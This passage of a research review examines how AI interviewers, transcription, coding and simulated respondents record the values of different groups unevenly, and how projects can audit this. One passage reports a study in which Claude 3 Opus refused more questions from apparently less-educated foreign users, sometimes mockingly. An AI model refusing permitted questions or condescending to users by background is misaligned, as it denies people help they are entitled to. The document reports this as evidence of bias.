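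Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* that a questionnaire may fail the invariance test in a country even though its questions mean the same thing there as elsewhere. When almost everyone in a country chooses the same end of a scale, answers vary little, which weakens the correlations between answers to different questions.

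Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answered that a strong link with an outside measure doesn't rule out bias. If people in rich countries gave higher ratings for reasons unrelated to their values, that bias would strengthen the link between the index and wealth. The Vietnamese question about army rule shows that this can happen. Inglehart and Welzel once reported a weak correlation between support for democracy and another measure, but said the correlation existed only because of Vietnam. Kurzman's reading of the questionnaire suggests that a mistranslation produced it. Correcting the error helped their wider argument, but nobody could have known that from the correlation.

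Both camps have a point, and which one matters more depends on what the numbers are for. Failing an invariance test doesn't prove that two countries' values can't be compared, and a rough index can still be useful for studying broad patterns across dozens of countries. But a value elicitation project needs to measure how many people in a particular community hold a value and how strongly, and a correlation with democracy doesn't measure that. Welzel's own work with Delhey and Newton on "most people" is a good reason for caution, since it shows that one short question can mean different things in different places.

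### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, can correct some differences in how people use a scale. All respondents rate themselves and the same imaginary person, and researchers use the ratings of the imaginary person to interpret the self-ratings.

Suppose Amina rates the importance of family duty in her own life as 4 out of 5, and Ben rates it as 3. Both then read about Maria, who visits her parents every Sunday but wouldn't move house to care for them. Amina gives Maria a 5 and Ben gives her a 2. By the raw numbers, Amina cares more about family duty than Ben does. But Amina rates herself below Maria and Ben rates himself above her, so Ben ranks higher when Maria is the reference point. One vignette like this gives three possible positions: below, level with or above the imaginary person. Two vignettes give five, and three give seven.

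King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Their main example was how much say people feel they have in government. People in China reported having more say than people in Mexico, where voters had recently removed the ruling party in a competitive election. The order reversed after the researchers adjusted for how people in each country rated the same imaginary citizens.

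The correction relies on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the person in the vignette. If Amina judges herself more harshly than Maria out of modesty, the method will understate how much she cares. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees the same level of the value in the description. Amina and Ben might not, because visiting parents every Sunday may look devoted in a city where most people live far from their families and neglectful in a village where most people see theirs every day.

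Vignettes work only if people understand them the same way in every language. That depends on translation, so the method can't correct for a badly translated questionnaire. Each vignette also adds reading, which is hardest for people who read slowly. A project would do better to use vignettes only for a few important questions, test them in each community first, and let participants listen to them.

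## Whether AI tools work equally well for every group

A project that reads its questions aloud in dozens of languages will probably use AI to do it. AI models already reply to participants, transcribe their speech, put their values into words and sort their answers. Some researchers also use models to answer on behalf of people who never took part. In any of these tasks, a model can omit a value, alter it or add one that nobody expressed. If such errors fall mostly on people with little schooling or a less common language, they create a recording gap that weighting can't correct.

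The evidence is much better for speech recognition than for wording or sorting what participants say. Researchers can check a transcript against a recording, so there are good figures on speech recognition going back years. They have no equally reliable record of what a participant values, so errors in the other two tasks are harder to count.

### Replying to participants

PRISM's participants wrote their own messages to chatbots and rated the replies. If a model gives worse replies to people who write poor English, their low scores may look like a difference in taste, which would alter their recorded values. An AI interviewer that underestimates someone may ask shallow questions and never get past the first answer, making it more likely to leave a value unrecorded.

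Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether models respond differently to people depending on their apparent background. They compared each model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with and without a short first-person biography placed before the question. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin, and one part of the experiment used pairs that differed only in education. The test used 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

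| Biography | Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | Claude 3 Opus, science | GPT-4, science | Llama 3, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 96% | 96% | 89% |
| American, more educated | 77% | 94% | 95% | 67% |
| Iranian, more educated | 77% | 95% | 96% | 77% |
| American, less educated | 74% | 92% | 96% | 74% |
| Iranian, less educated | 66% | 69% | 95% | 66% |

On science questions, Claude 3 Opus's score fell by about 4 points when it was given the less-educated American's biography and by less than 1 point with the educated Iranian's, but by 26 points with the less-educated Iranian's. GPT-4's score barely changed. Llama 3 did badly with every biography in this test, including the educated American's, so education can't explain most of its drop.

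Claude also refused to answer about 11% of the questions from less-educated foreigners, compared with under 4% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less-educated users contained condescending or mocking language. In one refusal, quoted in the paper's 2024 version, Claude told the user that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

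These users were invented, and GPT-4 wrote most of their biographies when asked for somebody "very uneducated" who, in some cases, "speaks poor English". Few real participants introduce themselves that way, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that such caricatures may exaggerate the results. Exam questions are also very different from questions about values, and all three models are obsolete. The study is good evidence that signs of little schooling can affect a model's responses, but weak evidence of how strongly they affect those of today's models. As a simple precaution, projects can withhold participants' answers about their education and country from the AI interviewer, though the model may still infer these details from how people write.

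*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, September 2026) tested whether AI models give better replies to requests written in more fluent English. The researchers took real requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate each into several English versions of differing fluency. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and another model scored the replies out of 5. The researchers graded several aspects of fluency from 1 to 4, and each one-grade increase in a single aspect was associated with a score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Going from the worst grade to the best on one aspect would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

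The two aspects that mattered most were mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation, and content, meaning how relevant and well developed the request was. Content has little to do with fluency, since a vague request gives any reader less to work with. The translations also lost some meaning, and human checkers rated them 4.1 out of 5 for preserving it. Part of the effect therefore probably comes from missing information rather than a reaction to poor English. But real participants who struggle to explain themselves in a second language also leave information out.

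### A test with real users

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Participants chatted in English with a customer service agent running on GPT-4o and tried to complete tasks such as returning an order. Software then checked whether the agent had made the right changes and passed on the right information. Most groups had about 40 members.

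White speakers of Standard American English succeeded in 50.6% of tasks, compared with 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52% and 33%, though the 33% comes from only 22 people. Young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria succeeded in 44% to 46% of tasks, which was not reliably different from the 49% for young speakers of Standard American English.

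A project that checked only whether its tool worked in several countries would have missed the largest gap, which was within one country. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the Black and White participants, and either the customer or the agent may cause a task to fail. But interviews also depend on both sides understanding each other. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and would surely complete more of the tasks, but they may not complete them equally often for both groups. Projects could check this cheaply by running the same test with an interview instead of the shop.

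### Performance across languages

Current models have nearly closed the gap between languages on exam questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores for its latest models on Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 42 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's score in English.

| Claude model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
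| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Fable 5.2 scores within 2% of its English result even in Yoruba. The smaller Haiku 5.5 does noticeably worse, and the ratio of its Yoruba score to its English score understates the gap. If both models answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, Haiku's error rate would more than double in Yoruba, from 10% to about 22%, while Fable's would rise only to about 11%.

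The difference matters because a project with tens of thousands of interviews has good reason to choose a cheaper, faster model. Anthropic also let the models think for as long as they could before answering, which a live interviewer can't do without keeping people waiting. A project that tests its interviewer with the strongest model and then runs the interviews on a smaller one could introduce a language gap that its tests didn't show.

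Tens of millions of people speak Yoruba, so these figures don't cover the languages with the least data. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) covers over 2,600 languages and finds that three models' accuracy was low overall and correlated closely with the amount of digital data in each language. But the questions were about grammar, and a model, like most people, may converse well in a language whose grammar it can't describe.

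Older models handled some African languages much better than others. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, while GPT-4o understood Wolof poorly. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) tested three popular models on a comprehension task in 12 languages. The models did better in several Romance languages than in English, but worse than people in all 12 languages.

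An interviewer needs comprehension more than general knowledge. A model can answer chemistry questions in Yoruba and still misread a proverb someone uses to explain why they took in a cousin's children. It distorts the person's value if it takes the proverb literally, and misses the value entirely if it ignores the proverb.

### Hearing what people say

Researchers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate:

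word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words the person said, S the number the software replaced with others, D the number it dropped and I the number it added. The measure counts all words equally, so it is a rough guide to lost meaning. Suppose somebody says "We don't leave our old people alone." If the software writes "lone" for "alone", it gets one word in seven wrong, but the meaning is still clear. If it drops "don't" instead, the error rate is the same, but the transcript records the opposite value.

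Koenecke, Nam and colleagues drew wide attention to the gap between dialects with *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). They ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, then compared the output with human transcripts. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, 23% of the recordings of Black speakers produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those of White speakers.

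The speech recognition systems made more errors when speakers used more features of African American English. Black speakers in Rochester used relatively few of these features, and their error rates were about as low as those of White Californians. The gap between Black and White speakers was just as large when they said identical phrases, which suggests that pronunciation rather than vocabulary explains it.

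More recent word error rates are lower but still differ between groups. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports rates for four groups in the Pacific Northwest, including the Yakama, a Native American people.

| System | White | African American | Chicanx | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
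| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

The choice of system made more difference than the speaker's background. Amazon's software transcribed every minority group more accurately than the other three systems transcribed White speakers. A project can therefore reduce errors for everyone by testing systems on recordings of its own participants before choosing one. The gap between groups may remain, though, since Amazon's error rate for Chicanx speakers was still nearly twice its rate for White speakers.

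Waiting for newer software may not help. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern English accent with the accent on which the systems performed worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese speakers of English. It narrowed reliably over time in only two sets. The newest system tested, which Meta released in November 2025, had about the same gap for Irish English as the average over the whole period.

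Comparing the worst-served accent with a standard one gives a larger gap than most speakers would experience. The series also mixes different companies' products. The largest setback, a 65-point rise in errors for one accent, was between a version of OpenAI's Whisper and a Meta system designed to cover over 1,000 languages. A project could have kept using Whisper. The finding about developers' checks before a release is more persuasive. Of 61 evaluations that developers reported for these systems, only 12 took any account of accents, so a company could easily release software that had become worse for some speakers without noticing.

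Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied two features of African American English that cause speech recognition errors. Speakers may shorten the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes'", or leave out "is" and "are", as in "She happy." The researchers ran 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers through five systems. Shortened endings mainly caused errors in the shortened word itself, while a missing verb raised the error rate for the whole utterance. When both features occurred together, their effects added up but did not clearly make each other worse. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce either effect.

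Mojarad and Tang cite research in which African Americans reported changing how they spoke so that speech recognition software would understand them, and felt that the technology was not made for them. Someone focused on adjusting their speech may say less about what they care about, and comparing the transcript with the recording would not reveal what they left out.

Transcription software now covers far more languages than it did two years ago. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents a family of Meta models that transcribe over 1,600 languages, more than 500 of which no earlier system had covered. The models got fewer than one character in ten wrong in about 90% of the 1,130 languages that had at least ten hours of transcribed speech for training. Another 549 languages, about a third of the total, had less than ten hours.

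Transcripts look more accurate when errors are counted by character rather than by word. If software gets 5% of characters wrong at random, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one error. A reader or a language model can often guess the intended word, but a model that guesses wrongly replaces what the person said with something more common.

Speech software can also add words that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and other colleagues found whole invented phrases in about 1% of their Whisper transcripts, more often when speakers paused for longer. The study focused on people with aphasia, a language disorder, but people searching for words in a second language also pause, so they may be affected too. The invented phrases read as smoothly as real ones, so the person coding the transcript has no reason to doubt them.

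Transcription errors don't make typing the safer choice for people who find writing hard. In the German experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, people who spoke produced about twice as many words as people who typed, and even a flawed transcript may contain more information than a short typed answer. Keeping the recordings also lets someone check the transcripts against what people said.

### Putting a value into words

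A model that drafts a value statement for someone can change it even if it has transcribed every word correctly. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) shows how easily this happens with ordinary writing. In the study, 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts on subjects tied to their culture, such as food and festivals. Some received AI suggestions for completing their sentences as they typed, and others wrote unaided.

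The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans' in both content and style. They also saved the Americans more time than the Indians. Indian participants had more reason to correct a suggestion, since the model tended to offer pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a festival. Anyone too tired or too unsure of their English to make the correction would have left the model's suggestion in their text.

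The model in the essay experiment only completed sentences, whereas a model that writes a whole values card has much more freedom. Suppose a participant says, "You don't let your brother's child go without." The model might produce a card called "Supporting Family Wellbeing", about noticing chances to help relatives thrive. This sounds close to what she said, and she may well approve it. But the card presents a duty that binds everyone as an opportunity. A chatbot that followed the card would encourage users to help a nephew if they felt able to, while one that followed her words would treat refusing as wrong.

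An AI tool can change the strength of a value as easily as its content. For example, a card that turns "you don't" into "it can be good to" keeps the subject but weakens the value. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people texted a chatbot for a month and then saw answers that a model had written in their name. They accepted these answers most readily when the model expressed a view as strongly as they would have, and objected when it relied on a stereotype.

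The tests by Zhou, Lin and Jurgens suggest another way wording could favour practised speakers. The models they tested rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes from a request into their replies, but the replies tended to match the request's organisation and vocabulary. If the same happens when a model writes values cards, a hesitant interview will lead to a card that is correctly spelled but loosely organised and plainly worded. That card could then receive fewer votes in Moral Graph Elicitation.

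Participants in that method often share cards, so one wording error can also alter several people's records. Printing a sentence or two of the participant's own words on each card would limit the damage, because voters could judge the value by what the person said.

### Sorting and summarising answers

Errors by AI tools matter most when they depend on who is speaking. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023), Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao compared language models' coding of interview transcripts with coding by trained people. The interviewees were Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and members of the surrounding communities, who talked about their hopes for their children. The models' errors varied with the interviewee's characteristics, so an analyst who relied on the models could have found false differences between groups or missed real ones.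 Simpler software that the researchers trained on the human coders' work made fewer errors and was less biased.

The models in that study date from 2023, and newer ones code text much better on average. But an average can hide the same problem. For example, Barari and colleagues give figures for their chatbot's categories across the whole sample, which don't show whether it did worse with short or clumsy answers.

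Yun and colleagues tested something closer to value elicitation. After the month of chatting, a model used each person's messages (159 exchanges on average) to predict how they would answer Schwartz's revised portraits. Its predictions agreed moderately well with people's own answers, but it overestimated how much they cared about self-direction (thinking and acting independently) and underestimated how much they cared about tradition.

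With only 20 participants, the size of these errors is very uncertain, and the model may not be their only cause, since people seldom mention tradition in casual chat even if they live by it. Participants complained that the model made too much of what they happened to say and missed cultural nuance. Even so, 13 of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values, which is another reason not to treat participants' approval as proof of accuracy.

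A model that tends to miss when people value tradition distorts the record even if it does so at the same rate in every group. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another value tradition highly, and the model overlooks a third of these cases in each group. The first group's recorded share falls to 40% and the second's to about 13%. The more traditional group loses 20 points while the other loses fewer than 7, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to about 27.

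Models can also file an answer under a value that the person didn't express. The share of a group that the record shows as holding a value is:

recorded share = c × t + w × (1 − t)

The share of people recorded as holding a value is tc + (1 − t)w, where t is the true share, c is the proportion of people holding the value whom the model labels correctly, and w is the proportion of everyone else whom it gives the label by mistake. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups value independence, and the model correctly labels 90% of them in both. If it also mislabels 5% of the others in the first group and 20% in the second, the recorded shares will be 39% and 48%, a 9-point difference that comes entirely from the model's errors. This might happen if the second group were poorer and the model labeled every wish for a better income as a wish for independence, since people in poorer communities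 more often mention money for other reasons, such as supporting their parents.

AI summaries carry the same risk as AI coding, but their errors are harder to notice. A category is either right or wrong, and two coders can compare their choices. A summary that leaves out one point in ten still looks complete, and the missing point is likely to be one that was odd or badly expressed by the model's standards.

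### How simulated respondents are made

Some researchers use models to stand in for people they could not recruit. In the simplest method, they tell a model that it is, for example, a 58-year-old farmer in rural Brazil who left school at 12, give it a survey question and record its answer. They repeat this with many descriptions until the mix of simulated people matches the census. In a more elaborate method, they build a "digital twin" of a real person by giving the model a long interview with that person or many of their earlier answers. They then ask it new questions.

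Simulating respondents with a language model is appealing when the alternative is to weight a handful of people very heavily. PRISM had only 19 participants whose schooling had ended at primary level or earlier, and a model can simulate a thousand more in an afternoon. Simulated respondents always finish the survey and can answer follow-up questions. Among the best results, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 Americans. The simulations predicted people's answers to a major social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Their accuracy also varied less across racial and political groups than that of simulations based on demographic descriptions alone.

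AI twins can help a project ask its existing participants more questions, but nobody can make a twin of a person who hasn't been interviewed. The project has to simulate people missing from its sample using demographic descriptions, which is a weaker method.

### Whom the simulations resemble

Later tests of digital twins were less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies with members of an American panel and with twins built from the members' earlier answers. Across 164 measures, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

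The last result is the biggest problem for anyone who hopes to fill gaps with simulations, because they seem to work best for the people whom ordinary online samples already reach. This fits the study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, in which models simulated Egyptians and Americans of higher class and education better than others.

Seshadri and colleagues found a similar pattern by having GPT-4o play the customer as well as the agent. They chose 18 tasks of widely varying difficulty, on which simulated customers succeeded half the time on average. Real speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost exactly the simulated average, but the simulation overestimated the success of African American Vernacular English speakers by about 11 percentage points.

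Even a correct average can conceal large errors, so the researchers also compared the two success rates at each level of difficulty:

calibration error = sum of w × |human success − simulated success|

The error is the gap between simulated and real customers' success rates, with each level weighted by its share of the human attempts. It was about 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among adults under 35, it was 13 points for speakers of Standard American English, 16 for Kenyans, 18 for Nigerians and 19 for Indians. Real Americans succeeded 31% of the time on tasks that simulated customers never completed, but did worse than the simulation on some easier tasks, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

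Some of this error comes from the design. The researchers graded each task on only five simulated attempts, so the simulation may have failed a task all five times by chance. But everyone faced the same set of tasks, so chance errors in grading can't easily explain why the simulation fitted some groups better than others. The choice of model for the simulated customer also mattered. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent's success rate rose from 67% to 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older Sonnet 3.7 as the customer.

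Simulations can misrepresent a group's opinions as well as its behaviour. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four models' answers with those of 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. For some groups, a model asked to speak as a member sounded more like outsiders imagining that group than like actual members. The models also gave a narrower range of answers than real members did.

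Answers that vary too little seriously distort a record of values. Suppose 60% of people with little schooling in some region put family duty before personal choice. A model that always gives the most likely answer would produce a figure of 100%, replacing the values of the other 40% with a stereotype of their own community. The error would also exaggerate the difference between that group and graduates, so researchers might believe their simulated sample had captured real diversity.

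### What simulated answers can add to real ones

Adding simulated respondents to a real sample makes the result look more certain than it is. If a project adds 981 simulated respondents to 19 real ones, the usual margin of error falls to about 3 points. But if the simulation is wrong by 10 points, the combined figure will be wrong by almost as much, and running the model more often won't reduce that error.

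A sounder way to combine simulated and real answers is to simulate answers for a large group, collect real answers from a random sample of its members, and use the real answers to measure the simulation's error. Suppose the simulation predicts 70% support across the whole group and 68% among the sampled people, but only 55% of the sample actually express support. The simulation is about 13 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the whole group is 57%.

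With the best choice of weights, the gain in precision depends on how closely simulated answers follow real ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 − r²)

Here n is the number of real people and r is the correlation between their answers and the simulated ones. With 200 real people and a correlation of 0.2, the average Peng and colleagues found, the project's results would be about as precise as a survey of 208 people. A correlation of 0.7 would nearly double the effective sample, to 392. The real people must also be a random sample of the group, so the project would still face the recruitment problem that the simulation was supposed to avoid.

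Simulated respondents are more useful before a study starts. A model can play a participant who reads slowly or misunderstands a phrase, and designers can fix the faults this exposes before real people see the questions. This costs little and records nobody's values. But the simulated participant will only have trouble in ways the model already associates with such people, so designers also need to watch a few real ones try the questions.

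## How to check whether each group's values were recorded

An auditor who sees only a project's final results can't tell whether a group's values are missing or the group agrees with everyone else. To find out, the project has to keep records from the first invitation onwards, including for people who left. It can then count the people who dropped out, compare its records with what people said, and test whether each group's answers affected the result.

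### Counting people at every stage

The count should start with the number of people a project invited from each group and continue through every later stage. A line above the counts can give each group's share of the population, so that a group nobody invited still appears with a count of zero.

Published demographic counts often leave out people who were recruited but whose responses weren't kept. *RealityTest* recruited 1,045 people and kept 784 after removing incomplete sessions and low-quality answers. Its demographic breakdown covers only the 784, so readers can't tell whether the filters removed more people from some groups than from others. Losses after recruitment can make a representative sample unrepresentative. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) describes a study in Singapore that started with a representative pool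 but couldn't keep it representative through the online discussions. It mentions technological barriers for groups such as elderly people.

Survey statisticians summarise such counts with the R-indicator:

R = 1 − 2S

S is the standard deviation of people's chances of responding, which researchers estimate from what they know about everyone they invited. If everyone is equally likely to respond, S is 0 and R is 1. S reaches its maximum of 0.5, and R falls to 0, when half the people are certain to respond and half are certain not to. If two groups of equal size respond at rates of 80% and 40%, the average is 60% and each group is 20 percentage points from it, so S is 0.2 and R is 0.6.

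A project can calculate R at every stage, always as a share of the people it invited. The table shows R at each stage for the hypothetical project that invited 1,000 people each from Group A and Group B.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | R | S divided by the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 60% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Finished | 54% | 24% | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Left a usable record | 51.3% | 16.8% | 0.66 | 0.51 |

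The last column matters because R is high when very few people respond, even if one group is much more likely to respond than the other. If 4% of one group and 2% of the other respond, S is 0.01 and R is 0.98. The first group is twice as likely to respond, just as it was when the rates were 80% and 40%. Dividing S by the average rate gives 0.33 in both cases. Online projects with low response rates should report this figure along with R.

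*weightflow* (2026), which presents software for weighting surveys, also describes partial indicators that show which characteristic accounts for an imbalance. These indicators cover only the characteristics a project recorded. A project that recorded people's age and gender but not their schooling could score close to 1 and still have lost most people who left school early.

Opt-in projects often can't calculate R at all. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, point out that response chances are undefined for such samples, and propose comparing the sample's make-up with the population's instead:

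index = 1 − ½ × sum of |sample share − population share|

If two groups each make up half the population but 70% and 30% of the sample, the index is 0.8, which means 20% of the sample would have to switch groups to match the population.

Hadfield and Konya applied the index to seven rounds of Global Dialogues, a survey of attitudes to AI run by the Collective Intelligence Project, where Hadfield works. The sample scored 0.99 on gender but averaged 0.34 on combinations of country, gender and age, for which a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 would score about 0.79. After weighting on those combinations, a typical round of 1,075 people was only as precise as a random sample of 189. The index doesn't cover education or language, so even a high score would not show whether people with little schooling took part.

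### How many people a group needs

Counting people shows whether a group is present, but a project also needs enough of them to say anything about the group. The usual margin of error for a percentage is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people in the group. When opinion is evenly split, the margin is about 14 percentage points either way for 50 people and 7 for 200. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

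Comparisons between groups are less precise because both figures are uncertain. With 50 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points, and with 200 in each it is about 10. A project with 50 speakers of a language could therefore easily miss a real gap of 15 points between them and everyone else, then report that language made no difference.

Sampling error is largest for small language groups. If 2% of a population speaks a language, a representative sample of 1,000 includes about 20 speakers, and the margin of error for that group is 22 percentage points. The project can instead recruit 200 speakers of each language it wants to compare and weight them down when it calculates totals. For 20 languages, that takes 4,000 people. A project that can't afford that many can still report what the small groups said, as long as it doesn't treat the lack of a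 clear difference between groups as evidence that they agree.

These margins also assume random selection within each group. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) compared opt-in samples with samples drawn from lists of addresses. In one opt-in sample, the average error for people aged 18 to 29 was 13.2 points, even after weighting on age, gender, race, education and region. In the matching address-based sample, it was 2.9 points. The error for 200 volunteers from a group may therefore be much larger than the 7-point margin.

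### Comparing records by group

Among the people who stayed, the easiest check is to compare groups by length of answers, number of follow-up questions, number of values recorded per person, and share of unusable records. Word counts are best compared within one language, because the same statement takes far fewer words in some languages than in others. People who switch languages during an interview are worth reporting separately, because *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) lists inconsistent handling of such switches among the possible faults of AI interviewers.

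Some people need few words, so a difference in answer length doesn't prove that a project lost anything. But short answers may also fare worse later in the project. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) tested this on Canada's consultation about its national AI strategy. The government collected over 64,600 responses from 11,383 people, sorted them with language models and human reviewers, and published both the responses and short summaries.

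Mahajan examined two topics, with 2,496 and 2,757 usable answers. Software converted each answer and each of the six sentences in the official summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A participant's score was the similarity between their answer and the closest sentence. Mahajan counted participants as excluded if they scored more than one standard deviation below the average, which was 16.9% of participants for one topic and 15.3% for the other.

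Those two percentages are less informative than they seem, because about 16% of people fall that far below the average in any bell-shaped set of scores. An excellent summary would therefore appear to exclude about as many people as a poor one. The differences between clusters of similar answers are more informative. On trust in AI, 88% of people in a cluster expressing distrust of technology and its oversight counted as excluded, compared with nobody in a cluster about building public trust. But under 1% of people in another critical cluster, labelled "Scepticism towards AI in education", counted as excluded.

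The shortest fifth of answers scored about 0.04 lower than longer answers that were otherwise similar, against an average of just over 0.5. The difference is small, and the measure is rough. Mahajan acknowledges that the measure can't distinguish an omission from a fair generalisation, such as summarising "AI will destroy the teaching profession" as a concern about lost jobs.

The Canadian data include no demographic details, so nobody can use them to compare groups. Mahajan's audit also excluded answers in French and answers of fewer than five words, which are among the first records to check for a recording gap. The audit is still one of the few published attempts to trace individual answers into an AI-assisted summary, and it was possible only because the government released the answers.

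### Blind coding by bilingual people

A more reliable check than similarity scores is to have two bilingual people, who can understand what participants said, separately code a random sample of interviews from each group. They should work from the original words, or from the recording if there is one, without seeing the AI's labels or the participants' education.

For each group, the comparison gives the AI's rate of correct labels among people who hold a value (c) and its rate of false labels among everyone else (w). The project can then correct the group's recorded figure:

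true share = (recorded share − w) / (c − w)

In the earlier example about independence, the AI recorded 48% of one group as holding the value, c was 90% and w was 20%. The corrected figure is (48 − 20) / (90 − 20), or 40%. Its accuracy depends on how accurately c and w were estimated. If only 40 people in the coded sample hold the value, c could be off by about 9 points.

Human coders also disagree with each other, and raw agreement can mislead. In *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), two people scored answers from AI-led and human-led interviews without labels showing which was which. They gave exactly the same score 53% of the time for how specific the answers were and 93% of the time for whether they were relevant. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.65 for specificity but only 0.37 for relevance. Nearly every answer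 got the top score for relevance, so the coders would have agreed most of the time by chance. The same will happen with any value that almost everyone in a group expresses, so projects should report both raw agreement and alpha.

Coders can only find what is in the interview. If the interviewer accepted a slogan without asking a follow-up question, the coders will agree with the AI that the person expressed a slogan. Bilingual coders are also likely to have had more schooling than many participants, so at least some of them should come from the participants' community. Social scientists have compared AI coding with human coding, as Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao did with the interviews in Bangladesh, but blind bilingual coding by group still appears to be only a proposal in AI value elicitation.

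### Asking participants whether the record is right

Participants know what they meant, so a project should show or read each record to the person it describes, in that person's language. Klingefjord and colleagues did this with values cards. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used a related check on summaries of many people's views. Five language models summarised 3,000 opinions collected from Americans on ten public questions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it.

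The raters had not contributed to the summaries, so their ratings measure how well a summary fits the wider public, not whether it kept what its contributors said. The researchers also asked AI models to predict the ratings. The models' answers never correlated with people's ratings above 0.4, so these models could not have replaced the participants. A smaller model trained on the ratings did better, at about 0.48. The researchers used that model to judge AI summaries and found that they under-represented minority views. This finding is plausible, but the model is a fairly weak judge.

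Confirmation rates are hard to compare across groups because people with less schooling are more inclined to agree with whatever they are shown. A project could measure this tendency by showing a few participants a record with one deliberate mistake, seeing who objects, and then explaining and correcting the mistake. Suppose 80% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates notice the planted mistake, while 8% of graduates and 4% of non-graduates object to their real records. Dividing each group's objection rate by the share who notice the planted mistake gives an estimated 10% of faulty records in both groups, even though the lower objection rate among non-graduates makes their records look better. This estimate assumes that real mistakes are as easy to notice as planted ones and that nobody objects to a correct record. The method is still a proposal, and participants' consent should cover it.

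### Randomised comparisons

These checks can show that a group's records are poorer, but not why. To find the cause, a project can vary one part of the interview and randomly assign people to each version. It might assign bilingual people to one of their languages, assign others to voice or text, or give some a human interviewer instead of an AI.

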